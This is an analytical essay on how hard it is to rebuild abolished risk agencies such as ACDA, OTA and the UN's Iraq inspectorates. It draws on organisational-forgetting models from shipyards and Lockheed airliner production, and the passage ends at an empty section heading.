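# What Is Slowest to Rebuild After a Risk Agency Is Abolished

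## Three closed bodies and how to compare them

Governments and the United Nations sometimes set up a small public body to work on one large danger, such as nuclear weapons, a hostile state's germ-warfare programme or the side effects of new technology. They may later abolish it, which here means that it stops existing as a separate organisation because its law is repealed, it loses all its funding or it is absorbed into a larger department. A capacity is anything the body could do or draw on, such as trained staff, records, a long run of measurements, a right to be consulted or a budget. If a later government wants the body back, it can restore some capacities with a vote, but others take years to rebuild and some may never return.

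Intangible capacities, meaning memory and relationships, are plausibly the slowest to rebuild, but this needs checking against bodies that have closed. The main cases are the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the UN weapons inspectorate for Iraq, UNSCOM, with its successor UNMOVIC. The question now also matters for AI safety bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are public organisations that test advanced AI systems and advise government on their risks.

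### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

President Kennedy signed the law creating ACDA in September 1961. Graham (2008), a former ACDA official, explained the reasoning to a Senate subcommittee in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*. The State Department's main task is to keep up good relations with other countries. An arms control official may have to press Pakistan over nuclear weapons or accuse Russia of breaking a treaty, and the State Department bureau responsible for that country will often object. If both work in one department, the department usually puts short-term relations first. The law therefore made ACDA a separate agency, whose director could go straight to the President.

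The agency's best-known success fits this account. In the 1960s the State Department wanted a nuclear force shared with the NATO allies in Europe. ACDA pushed instead for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost alone in the executive branch according to Graham, and then led the U.S. side in the negotiations. Its legal duties were research, preparing and managing arms control talks, informing the public, and taking part in monitoring and inspection. The Congressional Research Service, in *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*, put its staff at about 250 and its appropriation for fiscal year 1999 at $41.5 million, when the State Department had nearly 19,000 full-time employees.

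ACDA had been in danger before. The Nixon White House cut its budget by 30 percent in 1973, and a new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt the agency within a few years. The threat that ended it came after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to fold three foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. In April 1996, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made him abolish one of them, and most people assumed he would have picked ACDA.

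Then the administration needed Helms to release the Chemical Weapons Convention, which his committee was holding up. The treaty was about to enter into force on 29 April 1997. On 17 April the Senate leadership announced that it would schedule the debate, and the next day the White House announced that ACDA would merge into the State Department. Officials called the timing a coincidence, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Graham described a link between the two. Congress wrote the merger into an omnibus spending law that Clinton signed on 21 October 1998, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

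The law abolished ACDA and gave its functions to the Secretary of State. Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999), a short account of the last day, reports that four ACDA bureaus and one State Department bureau became three bureaus at State, and that ACDA's director, John Holum, stayed on as the acting under secretary in charge. According to Government Executive's *Less Reform Than Meets the Eye* (1999), the official running the reorganisation promised that the total number of jobs would not be cut and that no one would lose rank or pay, but he did not rule out that the staff would shrink as people left.

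### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded OTA in 1972 because it felt outmatched by the executive branch, which produced most proposals for new technology and supplied the experts who testified for them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). OTA's job was to give congressional committees early notice of a technology's probable effects, good and bad. It laid out options without recommending one. Its governing board consisted of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director, who had no vote.

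Over two decades, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products on subjects from energy to health care to missile defence. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. From 1985 on, Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, and OTA relied heavily on outside contractors for fields its own staff did not know.

Critics complained that OTA was slow, since a full report could take 18 months or more and Congress sometimes voted before it was finished. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, especially after it cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Critics also argued that other bodies already did the same work, and this argument prevailed in 1995, when the new majority was looking for ways to shrink government. Representative Amo Houghton proposed to preserve OTA's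 function by moving most of its money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut the budget from $22 million to about $15 million and eliminated 50 of 190 jobs. Congress did not enact his plan. It gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and funding ended in February 1996. Congress has never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA.

### The inspectors for Iraq

UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, was created under the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 obliged Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these weapons, see to their destruction and then monitor Iraq so that it did not acquire them again. It also helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM's inspectors had the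 right to enter any site without notice, take samples, copy records and install monitoring equipment.

According to the United Nations, UNSCOM had sent out more than 250 inspection missions by December 1998, and more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on its teams by the end of 1999. The permanent organisation was much smaller, with some 120 staff in New York, Bahrain and Baghdad and about 45 aircrew, according to an earlier United Nations account from about 1997. Cash spending ran at $25–30 million a year, most of it from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil sales. Governments also lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice that, which brought the full cost to somewhere near $75–90 million a year.

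The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let them return, according to the Washington Institute. The executive chairman's term ran out the following June and nobody succeeded him. On 17 December 1999 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's mandate, but its staff were employees of the United Nations, a difference from UNSCOM that UNMOVIC (2002) stressed.

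UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, and its teams withdrew just before the American-led invasion. The commission stayed open in New York but did no more inspections. At the end of February 2007 it had 34 professional core staff at headquarters (UNMOVIC, 2007). The Security Council ended its mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007). The office closed on 29 February 2008 (Security Council Report, *Iraq (UNMOVIC)*, 2008).

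### What each kind of closure leaves behind

When a department absorbs an agency, the staff remain but lose their standing. At a briefing on the eve of the merger, Holum told reporters that ACDA's negotiators, technical experts and lawyers would bring "a great deal of historical knowledge" into the State Department (*Absorption of ACDA Into State Department*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). The merger ended a separate agency that worked only on arms control, along with a law that gave arms control the same priority. The merger terms tried to compensate by giving the new under secretary an independent voice.

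A host department can also rearrange what it has absorbed, so losses can come late and in stages. The State Department set up a Bureau of Arms Control on the day it absorbed ACDA. The Office of the Historian's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control* lists only two heads for the bureau, the second of whom left in 2005, the year the Secretary of State announced its merger with the nonproliferation bureau. Graham also saw that a determined director could revive even a neglected ACDA while it existed, as Iklé had done, but that the merger with State left no separate structure to revive.

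OTA, by contrast, lost its organisation but kept its founding law. On paper, it may still demand information from any executive agency, and its board may still issue subpoenas. Congress could reopen it without passing a new founding act, but would have to fund it, appoint a new board and advisory council, and find a staff, since no other office took over the old staff as a unit.

UNSCOM's closure in 1999 was more a replacement than an abolition. Its mandate passed to UNMOVIC, which went on pursuing the disarmament questions UNSCOM had left open, and Iraq's obligations stayed in force. In 2007, the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate with no successor and no host. It asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive parts of the archives under strict control and to pass the unspent money to Iraq. UNMOVIC had also kept a roster of trained outside experts whom it could call up at short notice. The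 Council encouraged member states "to maintain similar expertise for the future" but did not require them to do so.

### Waiting time and rebuilding time

How long a capacity is missing depends on politics as well as on the capacity itself. Waiting time is the number of years between abolition and a political decision to rebuild. Rebuilding time is the number of years from that decision until the capacity returns to its former level.

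OTA shows why the time a capacity has been missing should be kept separate from the time needed to rebuild it. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the options in April 2020, the office had been without a budget for about a quarter of a century, and a House attempt to restart it with $6.0 million had just failed. Ranking capacities by years of absence alone would therefore put OTA's appropriation among the hardest things to restore. Yet a budget is about the easiest thing to rebuild, because Congress need only decide to add a single line to the yearly spending act. A staff would take longer, and OTA's own beginnings give a rough idea of how long. Congress passed the founding act in October 1972, and the office reported 42 staff for fiscal year 1974 and 151 for fiscal year 1977. It therefore took five years at most to reach full size from nothing, though that is little evidence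 of how good the new people were.

The two periods can still affect each other. If *W* is the waiting time and *R* the rebuilding time, the total absence is

$$A = W + R(W)$$

where *R* may itself depend on *W*. For money it hardly does, since a vote takes as long after thirty years as after three. For know-how that people carry in their heads, *R* probably rises with *W*, because the people who could teach it retire or forget. A long wait then does damage that a short one would not, and the slope of *R* matters as much as its starting value.

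The Iraqi case fits the definitions less neatly. The same resolution closed UNSCOM and founded UNMOVIC, so the waiting time was zero. But Iraq had already been without UNSCOM's inspectors for a year, and almost three more years passed before UNMOVIC's first inspection. Part of that delay was spent building the organisation, and part was due to Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors, which more hiring in New York could not have shortened. When a capacity requires another party's consent, its rebuilding time partly depends on that party's politics.

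### How far the evidence reaches

Three cases, or four with UNMOVIC counted separately, are too few for statistical analysis. Two of the closures happened in Washington in the same decade, and the same change of majority in Congress led to both. Only UNSCOM got a direct successor. We can argue well for a ranking of what is slowest to rebuild from these cases, but a few more closures could change it.

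Other changes at the time make it hard to isolate the effects of closing these bodies. In 1997 the White House presented its plan as an end to "bureaucracies originally designed for the Cold War", as quoted in Mendelsohn's *Clinton Announces Reorganization Plan, ACDA To Lose Independent Status*. If American arms control weakened after 1999, the merger may have caused it, or the Soviet Union's disappearance may have made the work seem less urgent. The next administration also wanted fewer treaties. Graham blamed its appointments as well as the new structure, and said the arrangement might have worked with other people in charge. The effects of closing UNMOVIC are even harder to isolate, because a war removed the government it was inspecting and an American-led search then took over the hunt for weapons.

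Much of the record is also testimony from people with a stake in the verdict. Graham was asking Congress to re-establish the agency he had worked for. Holum praised the merger while holding the post it had created. Senator Orrin Hatch argued against the agency in *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future* (Hatch, 1994), telling the Senate that the State Department had led arms control negotiations for three decades and that other departments duplicated everything ACDA could do. He had a point about numbers, since the State Department alone had more people working on arms control than ACDA did, and by his incomplete count abolishing the agency would have cut federal arms control spending by only about 10 percent. But he relied on a report by ACDA's own inspector general, who had found the agency failing at its legal duties and wanted to revive it.

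Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House effort to defund OTA, conceded in the debate that it had "done a good job" and had "good, solid professionals", which makes it harder to blame the closure on poor work. Accounts written before anyone knew the outcome also deserve more weight than later ones. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) is a good example for ACDA. It found that experienced staff had already left in many areas, that foreign governments were turning to other offices, and that the agency still led in expertise only in a few fields, such as chemical disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. It also credited ACDA's institutional memory with a large part in the Chemical Weapons Convention and warned against letting the agency decline further. In an oral history published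 by ADST (2016), Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 1990 to 1997, remembered ACDA in those years as "under attack and crippled".

A good part of ACDA's losses, then, came before 1999, while it was still independent. Bodies that are abolished tend to be weak already, so anyone who simply compares before and after will attribute earlier damage to the closure. "Former level" also needs a date, because restoring the ACDA of 1998 would be a much smaller job than restoring the agency that pushed through the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

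## Budgets, offices and statutes

Money, premises and a legal mandate look the easiest to restore after an agency is abolished, because a legislature can supply them by its own decision. Funding requires an appropriation, the act that lets an office spend a given sum in a given year. Premises require a lease, furniture and a computer network. Hiring requires job listings, although the people who respond may not be as good as the old staff. A mandate requires a bill, unless the old law is still in force.

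OTA might not need a new authorizing law, because Congress never repealed its 1972 act. According to the Congressional Research Service, if Congress appropriated money for the office, House and Senate leaders would appoint a new board, which would choose a director for a term of up to six years. The director would then hire analysts and find office space. The office would also need a new library and computers, because the spending act that closed OTA provided for the disposal of its property. That act referred to the "abolition" of the office, so Congress might also want to confirm that it meant the 1972 law to apply again.

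Reviving an abolished agency can take little drafting. In June 2001 Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey in the House, proposed a 17-line bill to do so. He took the 1972 act, retitled it the Office of Technology Assessment Reestablishment Act of 2001 and added $20 million a year for six years, according to Physics Today's *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress* (2001). The bill would only have authorised the money, so Congress would still have had to provide it in a later spending act.

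Congress has revived another office this way. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how other federal agencies make rules and decisions. Fourteen years later, in 2009, Congress brought the Conference back with one line in a spending act, which gave it $1.5 million. Ten years after that, the agency was receiving $3.1 million.

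### Attempts to refund OTA

Holt's bill began with 30 sponsors from both parties and eventually had 87 cosponsors, but it never got beyond a House subcommittee. Holt had not really expected it to pass as written. He was under pressure to change it so that members who had voted to close OTA in 1995 could support it without appearing to reverse themselves. "Congress doesn't reverse itself," he conceded to Physics Today. Others thought the old office had served them badly. Vern Ehlers, a Republican and the other physicist in Congress, signed on reluctantly and repeated the old complaint that OTA was slow. Newt Gingrich, who had been Speaker in 1995, wanted members to question leading scientists directly instead of reading analysts' summaries. Holt tried again in 2003 with 65 cosponsors, but that bill didn't get beyond a House subcommittee either.

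The prospects looked better in 2007, after Democrats won back Congress. Debbie Wasserman Schultz and Zach Wamp, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House subcommittee that writes Congress's own budget, both talked about reviving OTA, Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers May Revive Technology Office*. Wamp said the question was whether they could find the money. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the subcommittee that it would be cheaper to expand such work at his own agency. In June, Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican, put $25 million a year for OTA into an energy bill, but the committee took no action on the bill. The Congressional Research Service's list of every bill, resolution and amendment on the subject up to early 2020 has no entry for 2009 or 2010, when Democrats held both chambers and the White House and Congress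 was bringing back the Administrative Conference.

Supporters then asked for less. Holt in 2011 and 2014, and Mark Takano of California in 2016 and 2017, proposed amendments that would have given OTA $2.5 million, about 12 percent of its last full budget. Each would have taken the money from elsewhere in Congress's own budget, either from a fund for historic buildings or from the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings and grounds. The House rejected all four, the 2016 one by 223 votes to 179, and it rejected another amendment by Takano in 2018. OTA also had Republican support in these years. Government Executive's *Still Alive* (2016) describes a letter in favour of OTA that Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, and 13 other members sent to Speaker Paul Ryan in December 2015. Ryan did not act on it.

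Congress came closest to restarting OTA in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill for fiscal year 2020 that gave the office $6.0 million. That was less than a fifth of its 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation, so OTA would have needed several more increases to regain its former level. Senate and House negotiators left the money out of the final act and added $40 million to GAO's budget, part of it for science and technology staff.

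Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) put much of the blame on a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress had asked for advice. The article treated the study as a rejection of OTA, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Academy said it had not evaluated a revival, because Congress had been building up the same function at GAO since 2002. Either way, the study recommended strengthening existing offices, and it gave the negotiators a respectable reason to drop the funding.

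Takano also tried legislation, introducing bills in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its rules. None advanced. On 29 October 2026 he introduced a new version with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. It would amend the 1972 act, and many of its provisions address old complaints. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes a 14-day limit for answering members' requests for technical help and a requirement that the board balance formal assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable. But the bill specifies no funding, as FedScoop noted in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, and it was introduced with about two months left in the session.

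Supporters of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) rely heavily on artificial intelligence to make their case. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, the sponsors named AI first among the technologies that Congress must now deal with. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *I Want My OTA* (2026) that AI companies' lobbyists were offering draft bills to a Congress without the expertise to judge them. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (October 2026) argued that Congress gets more advice than it can use, much of it from people with something at stake, and that OTA's job was to work out which of the claims were true.

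Five days after Takano introduced the bill, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the old Congress hasn't passed the bill by then, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The subcommittee that would have to fund it will also have new leaders, because its chairman, David Valadao, and its senior Democrat, Adriano Espaillat, both lost their elections (Steptoe, 2026, *The Topline*).

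### Why the attempts failed

The law did not prevent Congress from reviving OTA, and the expense does little to explain why it didn't. The House rejected amendments to give OTA $2.5 million four times, and in 2019 Congress found far more than that for GAO. The amendments were politically difficult to support, though, because members who voted for them were also voting to take money from the upkeep of the Capitol.

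Republican hostility to OTA explains more. Gingrich still held in 2001 that liberals had used OTA to give their ideology "a gloss of science", and all five failed amendments came up in Houses with Republican majorities. But Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and again in 2021 and 2022, and did not refund OTA either. The November 2026 election result therefore makes a revival more likely, but still not probable.

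GAO's existence hurt OTA's chances of revival at least as much. GAO already had a budget, a staff and a head who could testify before the subcommittee, while only former employees and a few members of Congress spoke for OTA. Whenever Congress saw that it lacked technical advice, expanding GAO was easier to vote for than reviving OTA. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are now lobbying against a proposed House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Bodies that already handle OTA's subjects may well resist its revival for the same reason.

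The closure also meant that OTA's supporters, rather than its opponents, needed a majority. OTA lost its funding by one vote in a House–Senate conference in 1995, according to Physics Today. Had it survived, its opponents would have needed another majority to close it the following year. Since then, its supporters have had to win in the House, the Senate and the negotiations between them in the same year, and in 2019 they won only in the House.

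Even the length of OTA's absence became an argument against reopening it. Michael McCord, who sat on the Academy's panel, said that Congress's 25 years without the office had weighed heavily in the panel's advice. By that reasoning, the case for reopening an office gets weaker each year it stays closed, however good its work was.

OTA's funding was supposed to be quick to restore, but it has been missing for more than thirty years. A critic could fairly reply that nothing blocked Congress, and that it had simply found it could manage without OTA. Much of the record fits that reading too, although the House majority of 2019 evidently disagreed.

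### Why the shell may matter more than its price

Graham argued, in effect, that a body under threat should keep its budget and statute even if they are easy to replace. In his view, a separate legal structure is valuable because the other capacities can return through it.

The influence of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had always depended on whether the President and the Secretary of State trusted its director. A director without their trust would be ignored, so bad periods were bound to come. One of the worst came in 1973, after Senator Henry Jackson had attacked the SALT I agreements, the first American–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons, which ACDA's director had negotiated. The Nixon White House cut the agency's budget by 30 percent, and its spokesman, Ron Ziegler, described what remained as "a research and staffing agency".

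Yet ACDA's structure was still there when Fred Iklé began rebuilding the agency. His post was established by law, and the agency still had 70 percent of its money. He only had to persuade people to let the existing agency do its job again, not to found a new one. For many years, Congress also regarded ACDA as its own creation and protected it.

The 1999 merger ruled out this kind of recovery because it left no agency for a strong director to lead. ACDA's negotiators had foreseen this and tried to build a substitute into the merger terms. A presidential directive of June 1998 and a reorganisation plan set out the new under secretary's powers, including a route to the President. Graham said the plan was authoritative and that nobody was supposed to change it without further legislation. In July 2005, however, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced a reorganisation that, in his view,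 gutted the compromise. He concluded in 2008 that Congress needed to legislate again, preferably to re-establish an independent agency or, failing that, to enforce the 1998 terms.

This argument is strong, but it rests on one recovery, which Graham describes in a single sentence without saying how much of the budget or staff came back. Iklé may have succeeded because the White House had become friendlier to arms control. In that case, the legal structure would have been necessary but far from sufficient.

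### A plan that survived only on paper

Five years later, John Holum, who had led ACDA into the merger, wrote in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that the 1999 plan "still exists in law, if not in life". So Graham was not quite right that the merger had left no structure. A legal structure approved by Congress remained, and on paper a Secretary of State could have revived it without a new law.

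Holum called that the most straightforward approach but advised against relying on it. He saw no reason to think the State Department would respect the plan more the second time. The department had run the new structure as intended for only the last 20 months of the Clinton administration. After that, the under secretary disdained formal arms control, and the Secretary of State, in Holum's view, gave the matter no real thought. Meanwhile, the department's managers reopened disputes they had lost in the merger talks, and the plan came with no dedicated staff or budget for resisting them.

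He doubted that Congress could recreate the old ACDA either. Some parts of it, including its small and efficient administration, probably could not be recovered. He preferred a new independent agency that would borrow administrative services from the State Department or elsewhere. It would need its own relations with Congress and protected funding, so that the host could not "starve it into submission". ACDA had kept these in 1973 and lost them in 1999.

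OTA is a similar case. Its founding act still allows a committee chairman to order a study from the office. Government Executive reported that John Costello, who worked for the House oversight committee, told a meeting in 2016 that people joked about this and asked what was stopping the Speaker from appointing a new board. He admitted that the board would have no power without funding. Because of the act, OTA's supporters don't need to write a new charter, but the office itself has not been preserved.

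Graham's argument therefore needs to be narrower. A legal shell helps the other capacities return if it still has a head, some staff and a budget that the head can ask Congress to increase. A shell without these mostly saves drafting time. It still has some value, since the Administrative Conference returned after losing all its funding, but Congress had to decide to fund the Conference again, just as it would have had to decide to found a new agency.

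### Recalling staff within days

An agency that still exists can regain staff quickly, as a recent case shows. On 13 February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed some 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons (Flatoff, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*, 2025). By late the next evening, the agency's acting director, Teresa Robbins, had issued a memo cancelling all but 28 of the dismissals (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers*, 2025).

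Sources disagree about how many people the government dismissed. The Energy Department said at the time that fewer than 50 people had lost their jobs, most of them in administrative and clerical work. In a written reply on Senator Ed Markey's website, NNSA later counted 177 termination notices, of which it had rescinded 150. The remaining 27 is close to the number in Robbins's memo, so the sources differ much less on how many dismissals stood.

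NNSA could reverse the dismissals quickly with one memo, mainly because it still had its mandate, budget and offices, and an acting director with the authority to reverse the decision. The employees had also been gone for about a day, so few could have found another job. Some had never received written notice, and two still had their work laptops, as NPR reported in *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025).

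Even so, NNSA had trouble recalling the dismissed staff because they had lost their government email accounts and it did not have private contact details for some of them. It had to ask the remaining employees to help reach them through supervisors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (2025).

Cancelling a dismissal does not restore everything, either. Representative Don Beyer disputed that the workers had their jobs back, citing one who had received conflicting messages, Exchange Monitor reported in *After backlash White House seeks to reverse most NNSA terminations*. One employee asked NPR why anybody would want such a job after the previous 24 hours. The work is specialised and not especially well paid, so the episode may have deterred future recruits to NNSA, a loss that would not appear in a count of rescinded notices.

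The State Department's Bureau of Energy Resources, which the administration closed entirely in 2025, was not restored as quickly. In April 2026, after the war with Iran had driven up energy prices, a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to reopen the bureau and rehire its staff. Reason's *Congress' Energy Crisis Solution* (2026) reported that a House committee was preparing in May to vote on a bill that would create a similar bureau under a new name. The article opposed the idea and argued that the closure had done no harm. The NNSA workers had an agency to return to, but about a year after the bureau closed, its supporters were still trying to restore it.

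## Institutional memory

The NNSA employees who got their jobs back in February 2025 had been away for about a day, so they had forgotten nothing. An agency that stays closed for years reopens mostly with people who never worked in the old one. They have to recover its institutional memory, which is what an organisation knows from its own past. Some of that memory is in records, some in routines and some only in people's heads, and a closure damages each differently.

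### Records, routines and people

Records include treaty drafts, inspection reports, photographs and databases. They are the easiest kind of memory to save, because somebody can box and store them. After a closure, they can still become useless to a later office if a host department refiles them so that nobody can find them, an archivist has to lock them away, or the equipment needed to read them disappears.

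A routine is a group's settled way of working, for example who drafts a report, who checks it and what they look for. A manual can describe a routine, but people keep it up only by repeating it together. A routine can therefore break down while everyone involved still has a job. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of how Lockheed built its L-1011 airliner, Benkard reports that aircraft industry executives believed even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back by upsetting workers' routines.

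The State Department took a similar risk in 2005 and 2006, when it reorganised the offices it had absorbed from ACDA. Holum recounts that a GAO review found the planners had worked from the top down, with little or no input from the people doing the work. They grouped topics that looked alike on the organisation chart. Pressing one country over its biological weapons and negotiating a worldwide ban both require biological expertise, but Holum thought the two jobs had very little else in common.

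Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully carry. The UN's weapons inspectors for Iraq had to consider how much of it remained in the country after the weapons were gone. On 29 June 2007, the day the Security Council closed the inspectors' agency, UNMOVIC, UNMOVIC's acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council's *5710th meeting* (2007) that the know-how lay in the memory of everyone who had taken part in the weapons programmes. Some of it might also survive in "cookbooks", written instructions for making a weapon. UNMOVIC therefore counted Iraq's weapons scientists among the capabilities the country might still have. Similarly, the UN's ability to inspect lay partly in its inspectors, and Perricos ended his last briefing by hoping that the UN would not lose their expertise.

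UNSCOM probably lost such knowledge even while it was open. Many inspectors and Council members expected its work to last no more than a year or so, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. National governments lent and paid for nearly all its staff and supplied inspection teams for one mission at a time. When a mission ended, the team members went home, taking much of what they had learned with them.

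The small headquarters staff knew the sites at first hand because the same people inspected them and assessed the results, but they had little time for deeper analysis. UNMOVIC put inspection and analysis in separate divisions and planned to rotate people between them, so that analysts would learn what fieldwork was like and inspectors would learn how others used their data. UNMOVIC later admitted that this arrangement had major shortcomings in practice.

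### A model of forgetting

Economists have tried to measure how fast organisations forget, mostly in factories, where losing experience should raise the cost of each unit. They start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that each time the total number of planes built doubled, the inputs needed for one plane fell by about 20 percent. In the traditional curve, experience is a factory's total output to date, so it can only grow.

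Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of American shipyards during the Second World War. In their model, experience wears off:

$$K(t+1) = \lambda K(t) + q(t)$$

*K*(*t*) is the stock of experience at the start of month *t*, counted in units of output such as ships, and *q*(*t*) is the number of units the yard finishes that month. λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the model becomes the traditional learning curve. If λ is 0.96, the yard loses 4 percent of its experience every month and has to keep building to replace it.

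The hours of labour needed for one unit, *L*, then depend on the stock of experience:

$$L(t) = A\,K(t)^{\theta}$$

*A* is a constant, and θ (theta) is a negative number that measures how strongly experience reduces labour. Researchers can observe output and hours but not experience, so they choose the values of λ and θ that best fit the hours.

Suppose λ is 0.96 and all work stops, so *q*(*t*) is zero. After *n* months, 0.96ⁿ of the experience remains. Half is gone in about 17 months (ln 0.5 / ln 0.96 ≈ 17), and about 14 percent remains after four years. Nearly four years passed between UNSCOM's departure from Iraq and UNMOVIC's first inspection, although UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's files.

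In this model, an agency can lose experience without closing. If output is the same every month, *K*(*t*) settles at *q*/(1 − λ), which at λ = 0.96 equals 25 months of work. If the agency then does half as much work, its stock of experience gradually falls by half. ACDA had been losing staff and influence for years before it was abolished in 1999, so by this reasoning it may already have lost a good deal of its experience.

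### Shipyards and airliners

The shipyard study estimated that yards lost about 15 to 25 percent of their experience a month, according to César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge and is quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* by the blogger kingcnut. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep between 3 and 14 percent of its experience after a year.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007), a later study of the same industry, found much lower rates of forgetting. Thompson built new data from original documents in the US National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo summarised his result as 3 to 6 percent a month and added that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take almost two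 years.

Benkard had Lockheed's direct labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011s it built between 1970 and 1984, when yearly output swung between 4 and 42 planes. Hours per plane fell as expected until the 112th, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. Then they rose. The traditional learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well but could not explain the rest.

He tried several other explanations first. A strike by Lockheed's machinists in the last three months of 1977 came too early to explain the later peak in hours, which came with plane 181, finished in March 1980. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during a slump, hours would have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. Letting experience wear off worked far better, and adding that one number to the model cut its total squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. In his preferred version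 λ was 0.96, which meant that 61 percent of the experience held at the start of a year remained at the end.

Turnover explains much of this, because Lockheed could lose experience even if no worker forgot anything. When orders fell, it laid people off, and when orders recovered, it often could not get the same people back. Its union contract made matters worse by letting senior workers move into better jobs as these opened up. One vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, each of which might require retraining.

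Individuals also forget. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, 35 paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then returned up to 114 days later to repeat the task. Among the 31 with usable results, the amount each person had learned and the length of the break accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

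The estimates lead to very different results once work stops:

| Experience lost each month | Half is gone after | Left after one year | Left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (shipyards, 1990 study, high end) | 2.4 months | 3% | almost nothing |
| 15% (shipyards, 1990 study, low end) | 4.3 months | 14% | almost nothing |
| 6% (shipyards, re-estimate, high end) | 11 months | 48% | 5% |
| 4% (Lockheed) | 17 months | 61% | 14% |
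| 3% (shipyards, re-estimate, low end) | 23 months | 69% | 23% |
| 0% (shipyards, if nothing was forgotten) | never | 100% | 100% |

Losing experience doesn't raise the hours needed per plane in the same proportion. Using a model that includes forgetting, Benkard estimated that doubling Lockheed's experience would cut the hours per plane by 35 to 40 percent, so losing half of it would add 54 to 67 percent. After a four-year stop, the first new plane would need roughly 3.5 to 4.25 times as many hours as before. The firm could still build planes, but much more slowly for a while.

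Some economists doubt the high rates of forgetting. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which used data from inside a firm, argued that earlier studies had left out other causes of rising costs and may have mistaken their effects for forgetting. The Minneapolis Fed article *Is forgetting a problem* describes two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They had seen what workers and managers do when production slows, and asked whether forgetting or some other disruption was to blame. The Lockheed figure of 4 percent is therefore a reasonable illustration, but it shouldn't be assumed to hold for every organisation.

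### From factories to treaties and inspections

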